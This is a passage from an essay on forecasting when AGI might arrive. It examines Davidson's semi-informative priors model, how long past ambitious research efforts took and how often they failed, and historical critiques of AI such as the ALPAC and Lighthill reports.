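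The Hindsight teams counted only contributions made after the Second World War, so they looked back only about 20 years. Research that peaked 20 to 30 years before an innovation would mostly have fallen outside that period. The teams also compared each weapon with its predecessor, which left out any older science that both had used.

A made-up example shows how much such a limit can change the result. Suppose an innovation depended on ten pieces of research, done 3, 7, 11, 16, 24, 28, 31, 40, 55 and 80 years before it. Three researchers could report different delays without making a factual error. One who looks back 20 years finds four of the pieces and reports a median delay of 9 years. One who looks back a century finds all ten and reports a median of 26 years. One who counts from the earliest piece reports 80 years.

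The article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine defends the shorter period. In the Hindsight timelines, the number of events declines further back than the five years before a system's development, so a longer search might have added little. This is a reasonable argument about how many events the teams missed, but it is less convincing about how much those events mattered, because a count gives the invention of the transistor the same weight as a small improvement to a fuse. The teams also had only about three months for each system, and older work is harder to trace. The article's stronger point is that TRACES covered many civilian technologies while Hindsight covered military ones. The studies might therefore have disagreed even if both had looked back equally far.

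Which period to use depends on the purpose. A government that wants to know when a new laboratory will produce useful results needs a figure like Hindsight's nine years. A field that has worked toward a goal since its founding is best compared with other fields from the time they became organised. By that measure, powered flight took 37 years, counting from the founding of the Aeronautical Society of Great Britain in 1866. Comparing AI since the Dartmouth meeting of 1956 with flight since Cayley's sketch is uneven, because the count for flight includes more than six decades before the field was organised.

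### Counting the efforts that have not finished

All these collections except the studies of conjectures consist of successes. Gross and colleagues left out failed technologies because they wanted familiar products with good data. Davidson acknowledges that he picked his examples because they had turned out well, and he divides one of his estimates of the annual chance of achieving AGI by three to allow for this.

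To see how much a correction might matter, suppose that for each of the 11 successes on his list there was another, equally ambitious effort that is still unfinished after more than 148 years, the longest any of the successes took. Only 6 of the 22 efforts would have succeeded by year 75, and the share would not reach half until year 148, so the median would rise from 75 years to 148. With a twelfth unfinished effort, fewer than half would have succeeded, and the median would be unknown.

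The correction is much smaller if the unfinished efforts are younger. The Kaplan–Meier method gives these medians for Davidson's 11 successes and 11 unfinished efforts of various ages:

| Time spent so far on each unfinished effort | Median for all 22 |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 75 years |
| 70 years | 82 years |
| 100 years | 136 years |
| More than 148 years | 148 years |

We can learn almost nothing from an effort that has run for only 20 years about whether such goals take 75 years to reach. Adding fusion power and other goals about as old as AI would therefore barely change the median, while adding goals people have pursued since the Middle Ages could change it a lot.

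The smaller corrections in the table are probably too small. When an unfinished effort drops out of the count at 70 years, the method assumes that its later chances resemble those of the efforts that remain, which here are six successes chosen because they succeeded. The method can correct for efforts that need more time, but it can correct for efforts that will never succeed only if the list includes enough old ones to reveal them.

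Davidson gives two reasons to think AGI resembles the successes more than the failures: a serious field would not keep working for decades on something hopeless, and most experts consider AGI feasible. Both points have some force, but alchemists also kept working for centuries, and many of the best minds of their time thought the goal was feasible.

Medicine has the best evidence on how many promising efforts fail, because researchers there chose their cases before the outcomes were known. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) followed up 101 articles, published in leading journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. By October 2002, 27 had led to at least one randomised trial, and 19 had led to a trial with a favourable result. Five had led to a licensed use, and doctors were using only one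 of those extensively.

A study of only famous treatments found that the typical one took 24 years. Another study followed promising findings forward, whether or not they succeeded, and about 5 percent led to treatments within roughly 20 years. If the annual chance stayed at that level, the median would be nearly 300 years. Even that is probably too optimistic, since findings that nobody had tested in humans within 10 to 12 years seldom reached human tests later. The comparison is loose because the two studies measured from different starting points, but no plausible adjustment of the start date would account for so large a difference.

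### What the durations can support

The figures show that 70 years is ordinary for a very ambitious effort. Seven of Davidson's 11 successes took at least that long. At AI Impacts' rate, about 66 percent of famous conjectures are still open 70 years after someone poses them. None of the 13 energy and consumer products took 70 years, but those times are counted from a working prototype, so they are a poor comparison for a field that has yet to build one. They would be a better guide to how long AGI might take to spread after someone had demonstrated it.

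The data can't support a precise forecast. Davidson's 11 successes are far from a random sample of all successes, and even if they were one, a 99 percent confidence interval for the median duration would run from 30 to 136 years. The conjectures are more numerous and better documented, but Davidson considers them the least informative of his four reference classes because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

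We also can't learn from lists of successes what share of ambitious efforts succeed, which may matter more than how long the successful ones take. Davidson wrote that he would ideally have collected success rates for fields with ambitious goals. That would require choosing the goals without knowing how they turned out. Reviewers of his report suggested using ancient ambitions that once seemed impossibly hard, such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Of these six, people have achieved only flying to the moon.

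A fairer test would use goals that scientists in some past year considered feasible. Someone could collect every major goal discussed in leading journals in 1900 or 1950, record when serious work on each began, and follow them all to the present, including the forgotten ones. It would be a large job. Project Hindsight, which covered only 20 systems and about 20 years of history, took roughly 40 worker-years, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine.

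## Turning years without success into a probability

People who have to plan for the next ten years need a probability of success, even if the record of past efforts is incomplete. One way to estimate it is to treat each year of research as an attempt and ask how likely the next attempt is to succeed, given that all the earlier ones failed.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise each day is fixed but unknown, and that before the first day every value between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. These assumptions keep her from becoming certain far too soon, as she would after three days if she relied only on the share of days with a sunrise.

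We can apply the same assumptions to a field that keeps failing to reach its goal. If the annual chance of success is *p*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of *p* from 0 to 1 is 1/(*n* + 1), and the same average for *n* + 1 failures is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that *n* failures will be followed by another, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance of success next year is therefore 1/(*n* + 2), a result known as Laplace's *rule of succession*.

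Between the Dartmouth meeting of 1956 and the end of 2020, AI researchers went 64 years without building AGI, so the rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for 2021. To get the chance of no AGI by the end of 2036, we multiply the chances of failure for each of the 16 years from 2021 through 2036: 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Almost everything cancels, leaving 65/81, or about 80 percent, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 20 percent.

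The same rule would have made an implausible prediction in 1956. With no failures yet, it gives a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. People already knew in 1956 that hardly any ambitious research project succeeds in its first year.

This early optimism still affects the forecast 64 years later. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived so far. Someone who also expected the problem to be hard from the start should give a lower probability. Davidson compares the rule to guessing that a month-old building will probably stand for about another month, which ignores what we already know about how long buildings last.

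### Davidson's version

Davidson published a more general rule in March 2021. We can think of Laplace's starting assumption as two imaginary observations, one success and one failure, made before the real ones begin. Davidson keeps the imaginary success but allows many more imaginary failures. If there is one success in *N* imaginary years, the chance of success in the first real year is 1/*N*. After *n* real years without success, there has been one success in *N* + *n* years, so the chance for the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*).

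The chances of failure over the next *m* years cancel as before, and the chance of at least one success is

*m* / (*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*).

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson's central choice of *N* for AGI is 300. After 64 years of failure, the probability of AGI within the next 16 years is then 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2 percent.

If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures, with 10 years left until the end of 2036. The chance is then 10/379, or 2.6 percent. (This uses Davidson's definition of AGI. Someone who thinks AGI has already arrived has no use for the calculation.)

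Nearly all of the fall from 4.2 to 2.6 percent comes from having less time left, rather than from six more years without success. The chance of AGI within the next ten years has hardly changed, from 2.7 percent at the end of 2020 to 2.6 percent at the end of 2026.

Much more depends on *N*:

| Chance in the first year | Chance within 100 years of 1956 | Chance by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | Chance by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
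|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% | 12% |
| 1 in 50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

### The four inputs

A forecaster has to choose the chance of success in the first year, which Davidson calls the *first-trial probability*. They also have to choose the number of imaginary successes, the year to start counting from, and what counts as an attempt.

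The number of imaginary successes, or *virtual successes*, determines how firmly a forecaster holds her initial estimate. One success in 300 imaginary years and ten successes in 3,000 both give a first-year chance of 1 in 300. But after 64 real years without success, a forecaster who started with one virtual success lowers her estimate to 1 in 364, while one who started with ten lowers hers only to about 1 in 306. In general, with *v* virtual successes and a first-year chance of 1 in *N*, the chance of success in the next year after *n* years of failure is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*).

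Davidson chose *v*, the number of virtual successes, by considering how far an estimate could reasonably seem to move after a run of failures. If someone starts with an estimate of 1 in 100 and sees 50 failures, using 0.1 virtual successes lowers the estimate to 1 in 600. He thought this was too large a drop for a result that was not very surprising. Using ten lowers it only to 1 in 105, which he thought was too small a drop. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1. For a first-year chance of 1 in 300, using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the 2020 forecast from 4.2 to 3.6 percent.

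The start date should be the year when failures become informative. Davidson mostly used 1956, but he also considered 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy a machine with about as much computing power as a human brain. Starting in 2000 raises the forecast only to 4.8 percent. One could also argue that people have been trying to automate their work since ancient times. Starting in 5000 BC gives 0.2 percent, but this assumes that a year in the Bronze Age offered as good a chance of building AGI as 2020 did. When Davidson gave less weight to years with fewer people, less economic growth or slower technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the forecast was about 3 percent.

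### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

To choose the first-trial probability, Davidson used four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; 1 in 300 on a cautious estimate, 1 in 50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| Major technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, perhaps below 1 in 300 | Weakly |
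| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

The first class rests on his list of 11 successes. Based on that list, he thought it unreasonable to give a serious field less than a 3 percent chance of achieving a central aim within a century, which sets the lower limit at 1 in 3,000 a year. His cautious estimate is a 25 percent chance within a century, and his optimistic one is a 50 percent chance within 50 years.

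The second class guards against expecting too many breakthroughs at once. Suppose researchers in ten fields are each trying to build a technology that would transform society, and each field started with a 1 in 100 chance of success per year but has failed for a century. By the formula, each field's chance is now 1 in 200 per year, so together they should produce one such technology about every 20 years. Davidson expected them to be rarer, so he took 1 in 100 as an upper limit on the starting chance.

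The third class works in a similar way. AGI can't be more likely to arrive in a given year than a transformative technology of any kind, and these have been rare. Davidson assumed that there had been two so far, and that they were more likely in years of faster technological progress. The figure for conjectures is the annual rate AI Impacts found.

These limits leave a wide range, and Davidson favoured values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. He called all four arguments fairly weak and said a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. Apart from the conjectures he trusted least, only the first class gives any reason not to choose a value far below 1 in 1,000, so his conclusion depends heavily on a list of efforts he picked because they succeeded.

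Davidson's forecast for 2036 is 4 percent. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to his work, mistakenly gives that figure as his best guess for the first-trial probability. A 4 percent chance in the first year would have led to a forecast of 15 percent.

### Counting research instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort in a fast-growing field, so Davidson also defined an attempt as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far.

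Davidson used a percentage because of a standard economic model of research, in which technology improves at a rate δ*LA*^φ. Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, δ is a constant and φ describes how much earlier progress helps or hinders later work. If φ is less than 1, as the history of research suggests, then *A* is proportional to *R*^(1/(1 − φ)), where *R* is all the research done so far. If φ is 0.5, *A* grows with the square of *R*, so each 1 percent increase in total research improves the technology by about 2 percent. Davidson then assumed that each 1 percent improvement in AI technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

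The alternative would be to give every researcher-year the same chance of success. In a field whose workforce grows exponentially, nearly all the probability would then fall within a few decades. Davidson thought nobody in 1956 could have known enough to single out such a period.

He still needed to convert his 1 in 300 per year into a chance per unit of research. He assumed the figure described a typical field, which he took to grow at 4.3 percent a year, as the American research workforce had between 1930 and 2014. For AI he used 11 percent, based mainly on the growth in published papers. At those rates, AI researchers do about two and a half typical years' worth of work each calendar year.

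In the formula, the 64 years up to 2020 count as 160 and the 16 years up to 2036 count as 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8 percent. The faster growth adds to both the past failures and the future attempts, but the future attempts matter more because the starting estimate of 1 in 300 already counts as 299 failures. If AI research kept growing at 11 percent until the end of 2026, the updated figure is 25/499, or 5 percent.

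The doubling from 4 to 8 percent depends on what counts as typical growth. Some individual fields grew by 8.6 percent a year, and when Davidson used that figure as the standard, the forecast fell to 5.1 percent.

### Counting computation

Davidson's third definition of an attempt is a 1 percent increase in the most computation anyone has used to train a single AI system. To compare computation with research, he used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed to reach a fixed score on an image recognition test by a factor of 44 over seven years, which is between five and six halvings. The total amount of AI research had roughly doubled in that time, so he counted one doubling of research as equal to about five doublings of computation.

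At that exchange rate, each tenfold increase in computation counts as about 11 typical years of research. Davidson measured growth from the computation one dollar would buy in 1956 to the computation used for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for about $4.6 million. Computation had grown by nearly 18 factors of ten, because its price had fallen by 11 factors of ten and spending had risen by almost seven. He expected the price to fall by another factor of 100 by 2036. The chance of AGI by 2036 would then be 7 percent if spending on the largest training run reached $100 million by that year, and about 12 percent if it reached $100 billion.

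His central estimate of 15 percent for computation is higher because he averaged this method with three others based on biology:

- One assumes a 50 percent chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years, about 10²⁴ operations. It gives 12 percent.
- Another assumes a 50 percent chance by the time a run uses as much as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past, about 10⁴¹ operations. It gives about 18 percent.
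- The last spreads an 80 percent chance evenly over the 20 factors of ten between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ operations, or 4 percent for each. It gives 22 percent.

The last two methods give high figures largely because they leave out most of the failures. They start the count at 10²¹ operations, about what a human brain performs in two weeks, on the grounds that developers would need to run an AGI for at least that long to get it working. GPT-3 had already used 300 times that amount, but developers had passed the threshold so recently that there were few failures to count. Davidson admitted that these methods were speculative and used more knowledge about AI than his approach was supposed to allow.

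For his overall estimate, he started with weights of 30 percent each on years, research and computation, and 10 percent on AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights to reflect that AGI had not been developed by 2020. The result was about 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18 percent.

### Spending has run ahead of the forecast

The overall estimate assumes that the most expensive training run will cost $1 billion by 2036. Davidson noted that spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. At that rate, it would have risen from GPT-3's $4.6 million to $1 billion by about 2025.

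Spending on training seems to have reached the level Davidson assumed for 2036 about ten years early. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said in 2024 that some models then in training cost nearer $1 billion. These figures are unaudited, and companies differ in what they include, but the conclusion holds even if they are off by a factor of two or three.

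This does not automatically make AGI by 2036 more likely in his model, because he counted growth in computation, not its level. Seen from 2020, growth to a $1 billion run by 2036 gives about a 9 percent chance under the method that converts computation into research. If spending had instead reached $1 billion by the end of 2026 and then stayed there, most of the expected attempts would already have failed, and new ones would come only from falling prices. The chance of AGI by 2036 would then be about 2.5 percent. If spending rose from there to $100 billion by 2036, the chance would be about 6 percent. Updating this part of the forecast therefore requires predicting how much further spending can grow.

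### Objections

Robin Hanson was one of the academics who reviewed a draft. His *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) contrasts ideal mathematical papers, which state all their assumptions in the introduction, with papers that make readers search the text for key assumptions. The published version has a table of the main inputs and a link to a calculator in which readers can change them. These make the assumptions clearer, but they also show how much the answer depends on the inputs a reader chooses. Moving from one end of Davidson's preferred range of first-trial probabilities to the other changes the calendar-year forecast by a factor of six.

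Another reviewer was uncomfortable with expressing this kind of uncertainty as a single probability distribution. We may give a 50 percent chance of heads both to a coin we know is fair and to one we know nothing about, even though we know far more about the first. Virtual successes capture part of this difference. After ten tails in a row, Laplace's rule would put the unknown coin's chance of heads at 1 in 12, while the fair coin's would stay at 1 in 2. Davidson also averaged several versions of his model, as the reviewer acknowledged. But the 8 percent alone doesn't show how uncertain he was, so anyone who quotes it should include the range of 1 to 18 percent.

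A commenter on the copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* posted to the forum LessWrong went further and called the approach useless, arguing that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all later trials.

Nobody could have measured the chance of building AGI in 1957, as the objection says, but the model doesn't depend on singling out that year. With one virtual success, a first-year chance of 1 in *N* is the same as even odds of success within *N* − 1 years, so Davidson's central assumption can be restated as a belief, held in 1956, that AGI was as likely as not to arrive within 299 years. In months, this is 3,588, and with 768 months of failure and 192 to go, the formula again gives 4.2 percent. Under Laplace's rule, by contrast, switching from years to months raises the chance of AGI in the first ten years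 from 91 to 99 percent. Somebody still has to choose the 299 years, and there is little evidence for any particular choice.

Another weakness is the assumption of a constant chance of success, which Davidson discusses at length in a reply to a review by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. One of his answers is to suppose that AGI requires several independent achievements and to apply the model to each.

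Suppose AGI requires two achievements, each with a first-year chance of 1 in 100. The chance of completing both is then 15.4 percent by 2020, 20.0 percent by 2036, and about 25 percent within a century, with the last figure the same as in the central case. If AGI had not arrived by 2020, the chance that it arrives by 2036 is therefore (20.0 − 15.4)/(100 − 15.4), or 5.4 percent, compared with 4.2 percent in the simple model. With 100 achievements, it is 6.9 percent. The chance rises with the number of achievements because success in the early years becomes very unlikely, which shifts probability to later decades.

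This answer holds only if we don't know how many achievements are left. If we knew that two independent ones were still missing after 64 years, even Laplace's generous rule would give only a 4 percent chance of getting both by 2036. The chance would be 0.8 percent for three and 0.03 percent for five. A sceptic who can name several unsolved problems therefore has a much stronger argument than one who points only to the years without success.

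But the argument works only if the problems are independent. If researchers had solved 997 of 1,000 problems, a model that treats the problems as independent would give the last three the same odds as if none had been solved. In practice, a single advance may solve several problems at once, and progress on most of a list is usually evidence about the rest.

Davidson also considered whether his method would make absurd events look likely, such as finding the philosopher's stone. He replied that the inputs should be different for the stone because people have searched for it for far longer, few are searching now, and there is much better reason to think it impossible. This is a fair defence, but it makes the forecaster's judgement about whether a goal is realistic an input to the model, so the model cannot test it. He also admits that the inputs are too rough to respond to small changes in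 the definition of AGI.

### Why the failures count for little

Seventy years of failure are weak evidence about the next ten years. Most of Davidson's numbers are debatable, but his model leads to this conclusion for almost any reasonable inputs, as does the simpler comparison of fast and slow fields.

Someone in 1956 who gave AGI a 1 in 300 chance of arriving in the first year would have put the chance of reaching the end of 2026 without it at 81 percent. Because that outcome was likely, it should not change the estimate much, and the annual chance falls only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. A pessimist who started at 1 in 1,000 moves even less, to 1 in 1,070. She now gives AGI a less than 1 percent chance of arriving by 2036, but she would have given about 1 percent for any ten-year period even if she had ignored the failures. To judge whether she is right, we have to ask why she thought AGI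 was so hard in the first place.

The failures count much more against extreme optimists. If we count calendar years from 1956 and assume one virtual success, the formula gives at most 10/80, or 12.5 percent, for the ten years after 2026, however high we set the first-year chance. To justify a higher probability, a forecaster has to argue that the early failures should not count, or that the coming years will contain unusually many attempts. Starting the count in 2000, for example, raises the limit to 28 percent.

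An extreme optimist can even become a pessimist after years without success, if they allow for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Suppose two people in 1956 both thought there was a 20 percent chance that AGI was impossible. If it was possible, one put the chance of success in the first year at 1 in 300, and the other at 1 in 10. By 2020, the first should have raised the chance that AGI is impossible to 23 percent, and the second to 67 percent, since an easy problem should have been solved long before. The second person would then give AGI a 5.9 percent chance of arriving by 2036, compared with 18 percent if they had been certain it was possible.

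### What the model leaves out

Davidson asks us to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only a short annual report on how much research and computation went into AI and whether AGI exists yet. She has never heard of a chess program or a language model. The 2.6 percent is a reasonable estimate for her if she counts only the years.

He left out AI's achievements so that forecasters could first settle on a starting point and then decide how far the other evidence should move them. In 2021, he thought that expert surveys and a detailed forecast based on computation pointed to higher probabilities than his own. He expected the limits of existing systems to lower the odds for the next few years, and thought that economic trends could either raise or lower his estimate.

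He made one such adjustment himself. His overall estimate for 2036 fell from 8 to 4.6 percent if he assumed that the state of AI in 2021 ruled out AGI before the end of 2025. Those years have passed without AGI as he defines it, so 4.6 percent is now the natural starting point for anyone who accepts his other inputs, before they consider what AI systems can do.

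## Past verdicts that a field was failing

Davidson's model leaves out what researchers have achieved. Critics who call a field a failure usually base that verdict on its achievements, and three such verdicts are now old enough to check. An American committee judged machine translation in 1966, the British mathematician James Lighthill judged the whole of AI in 1973, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert judged an early kind of neural network in 1969. In each case the critics could have been right about the next few years, the method or the goal without being right about all three.

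### Machine translation

By 1964 the US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation research for about a decade. At their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them. One member, Anthony Oettinger, had built the first mechanical dictionary and had since lost faith in machine translation.

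ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gave two possible reasons for a government to fund machine translation research: it might be a challenging science relevant to an agency's work, or it might soon make translation cheaper or better. The members concluded that agencies had mostly funded the research for the second reason, so they asked whether the government needed machine translation and whether it worked.

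The committee found no shortage of human translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation, and it puzzled the committee that anyone would spend heavily to mechanise "a small and already economically depressed industry".

The committee used a study of translation quality in which people read Russian scientific documents in three versions: raw output from the Air Force's translation system, the same output corrected by a person, and an ordinary human translation. The table shows how readers of the machine versions did compared with readers of the human translation.

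| Version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Correcting the machine output also used up most of the savings. The Air Force's corrected translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for in-house human translators and $33 for contractors. The service with 4,000 translators charged $16 per 1,000 English words. It guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days, while the average document took 109 days to pass through the Air Force's system.

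These were good reasons to stop buying machine translations in 1966, but the committee had weaker evidence that the research had stalled. It printed recent samples from four systems and invited readers to compare them with sentences from a 1954 demonstration, which were easier to read. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, suggests that this comparison was a major flaw. The 1954 program handled only a small set of sentences chosen in advance, while the later systems had to translate a scientific article that nobody had prepared for them. Although the 1954 results had encouraged the first-step fallacy, they were not a suitable baseline for measuring ten years of progress.

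Hutchins also found that the committee had stressed the negative side of mixed results. When it asked translators to correct machine output, eight found this harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six saw little difference. The report's main text quotes at length someone who found that correcting the output saved no time. In an appendix, the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper than raw machine output for documents with more than 20 readers, because every reader of the raw version lost time. This implies that raw machine output was already cheaper for documents that only a few specialists wanted to read.

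ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", but it did not call the goal unreachable. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT and was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible. Yngve thought a machine would have to understand what it was translating, and that nobody could predict how soon researchers would gain the necessary knowledge.

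The committee wanted that research to continue as science. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, proposed spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on studying language with computers. By the committee's count, the government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and related subjects in ten years, so Pierce was asking for more per year than the agencies had been spending. (Dreyfus had put the total at $16 million. Hutchins thinks American research on machine translation may have received only $12 to $13 million, because the committee's figure included other things, such as computer equipment.)

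The public and other scientists nevertheless concluded that machine translation was hopeless. Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, although he warns against exaggerating its effect. Several projects had closed before it appeared, and others continued into the 1970s. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, found only a few American institutions still working on the problem.

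ALPAC was right about the near term. One of the four samples it printed probably came from a forerunner of Systran, which the European Commission was using by 1990. Lam (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, reports that Systran conveyed the meaning of official documents reasonably well, but that people still had to edit its translations. Systran once translated "satellite channel" for him as *Manche de satellite*, using the French name for the English Channel.

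The committee was also right that the methods of the time were inadequate. Around 1990, researchers at IBM took a different approach and had a program learn from millions of sentences that people had already translated, many from debates in the Canadian parliament. To translate a French sentence *f*, the program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*). The first factor is the probability that someone would write *e* in English, and the second is the probability that *f* would be its French translation. The program could estimate both from examples, without a linguist writing rules for either language.

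Google launched a public statistical translation service in 2006 and began replacing it with neural networks in 2016. These systems needed far more text and computing power than anyone had in 1966. Yngve was right that something basic was missing, but the programs became useful while people still disagreed about whether they understood anything. Pierce came close to the eventual solution when he warned that experiments with miniature models of language were deceptive and asked for work with larger grammars, dictionaries and collections of text.

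### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research and asked Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. His *Artificial Intelligence*, written in 1972 and published the next year, presents what he called a highly personal view, formed after two months of reading and talking to researchers. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) argues that the council steered Lighthill beforehand, and that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems.

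Lighthill divided AI into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation:** machines that replace people at specific tasks, such as reading print, recognising speech or translating.
- **B, the bridge:** "building robots", by which he meant devices and programs that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job, such as playing chess or stacking toy blocks.
- **C, studies of the central nervous system:** computer models that psychologists and biologists can test against their data.

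He thought automation and brain research had clear aims and some respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped. In his view, the only serious case for building robots was that it would help the other two. He found that it had not helped them much, and concluded that AI was not really a single field.

When Lighthill argued that AI lacked applications, he held it to a high standard even in automation, where it had to compete with ordinary engineering. British engineers had built an automatic landing system for aircraft with a certified failure rate of less than one in ten million, while speech recognition worked only with very small vocabularies. He noticed that AI programs succeeded when their programmers supplied a lot of knowledge about one narrow subject. AI's long-term goal, a general-purpose problem-solver, seemed to him "as remote as ever".

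John McCarthy objected that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main scientific work. His *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* describes AI as the study of information and problem-solving, independent of any application and of how brains do it. For example, a chess player has to look ahead whether it is made of neurons or transistors.

McCarthy also used chess as an example of what this science could discover. Lighthill had written that a chess program's skill lay mainly in the formula it used to score positions. Early programmers had believed this too, but experiments showed that programs usually went wrong because they had not examined the right line of play. In response to the landing system example, McCarthy argued that the system worked because radio signals guided the aircraft to a straight, clear runway. A machine that had to find a dirt strip without radio guidance, and avoid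 any cows on it, would in his view need AI.

McCarthy had shown that a lack of applications did not make the research worthless, but outsiders still needed some way to judge it. He admitted that AI researchers often made this hard. Too many of them, he wrote, got a computer to do something new and published the result without explaining how the program worked, a habit he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. He judged the field only moderately successful, progressing perhaps faster than most social sciences and slower than many physical ones.

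He also argued that difficult sciences take a long time. In a 1973 memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, he compared AI's slow theoretical progress with genetics before the DNA breakthrough. In his *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), he asked why anyone should say the field had failed after 25 years. In the televised debate with Lighthill, he used turbulence as an example to make the same point.

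McCarthy's memory is the only evidence for Lighthill's reply that it was time to give up on turbulence, because the BBC cut the exchange. He wrote about it in 1990 and misdated the debate to 1974. AIAI's *BBC TV* (2017), a University of Edinburgh page about the recording, dates the programme to June 1973, and the file containing his outline is dated 22 June 1973.

Genetics was a flattering comparison because McCarthy already knew it had succeeded. Geneticists had also been successfully predicting inheritance for half a century before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Turbulence was a fairer comparison because scientists still did not fully understand it, but it showed only that research can be worthwhile without reaching its final goal. McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years for human-level AI and his example of the 150 years from Leibniz to Boole are also reasons for patience, but they would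 fit almost any rate of progress.

However, McCarthy made one prediction that could be proved wrong. Lighthill was disappointed that the best chess programs played only as well as an experienced amateur. McCarthy replied that he would lose a £250 bet if programs could do no better by 1978. He lost it that year, when David Levy, the Scottish chess master on the other side of the bet, beat one of the strongest programs.

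McCarthy also misjudged what was holding chess programs back. He thought they would have to recognise patterns of play to reach master level, and that better search alone would not be enough. But Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 largely by examining about 200 million positions a second. This counts against Lighthill too, because he had emphasised how quickly the growing number of possibilities cancels out the benefit of faster computers.

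*Lighthill 1973 Report*, a short account of the Lighthill report, describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and their funders that lasted almost a decade. A large research programme began only after a review in 1982. Lam, a former civil servant who had sat on a research funding board, thought the report's reputation did more damage than its contents, especially among the great majority who had not read it. He compared the board to a jury he had served on, whose members were often at a loss and grateful to anyone who expressed a strong opinion.

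Lighthill was advising only a British funder, so American experience offers a rough check on how much his report held AI back. In Sparck Jones and Lam's *Comments on Martin Lam's Article*, Lam cited a July 1990 newspaper report on the American AI industry. Market researchers had predicted annual sales of $4 billion by 1990, but estimates had fallen to hundreds of millions at most. If AI also disappointed people in the United States, the limits of its methods were probably a large part of the problem in both countries. The check is only rough because, as McCarthy pointed out, Congress pushed American military research toward short-term projects in the early 1970s.

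The computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones thought critics were overlooking how few people worked on AI. Cambridge had about 25 times as many graduate students in biology as in AI, and more than six times as many in physics. She was surprised that AI had made as much progress as it had. Lam replied that molecular biology attracted students because it had produced results. Both may have been right, in which case judging a field to be failing can help cause it to fail by discouraging people from joining.

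Lighthill refused to speculate beyond the year 2000, and his broad forecast held until then. He reported a general view that it was unrealistic to expect the twentieth century to produce highly general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge, and none appeared. He expected specialised programs to do best, and the main commercial successes of the 1980s were expert systems, which applied specialists' knowledge to narrow problems.

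Some of Lighthill's detailed judgements were too pessimistic. Lam thought machine translation had turned out better than Lighthill expected. Lighthill wrote that recognising handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. After 2000, his preference for narrow programs became a poor guide to AI. A single language model can now translate, write programs and answer questions on thousands of subjects. Lighthill was right that the general methods of 1972 didn't work, but their failure was weak evidence against general methods that nobody had yet tried.

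### Neural networks

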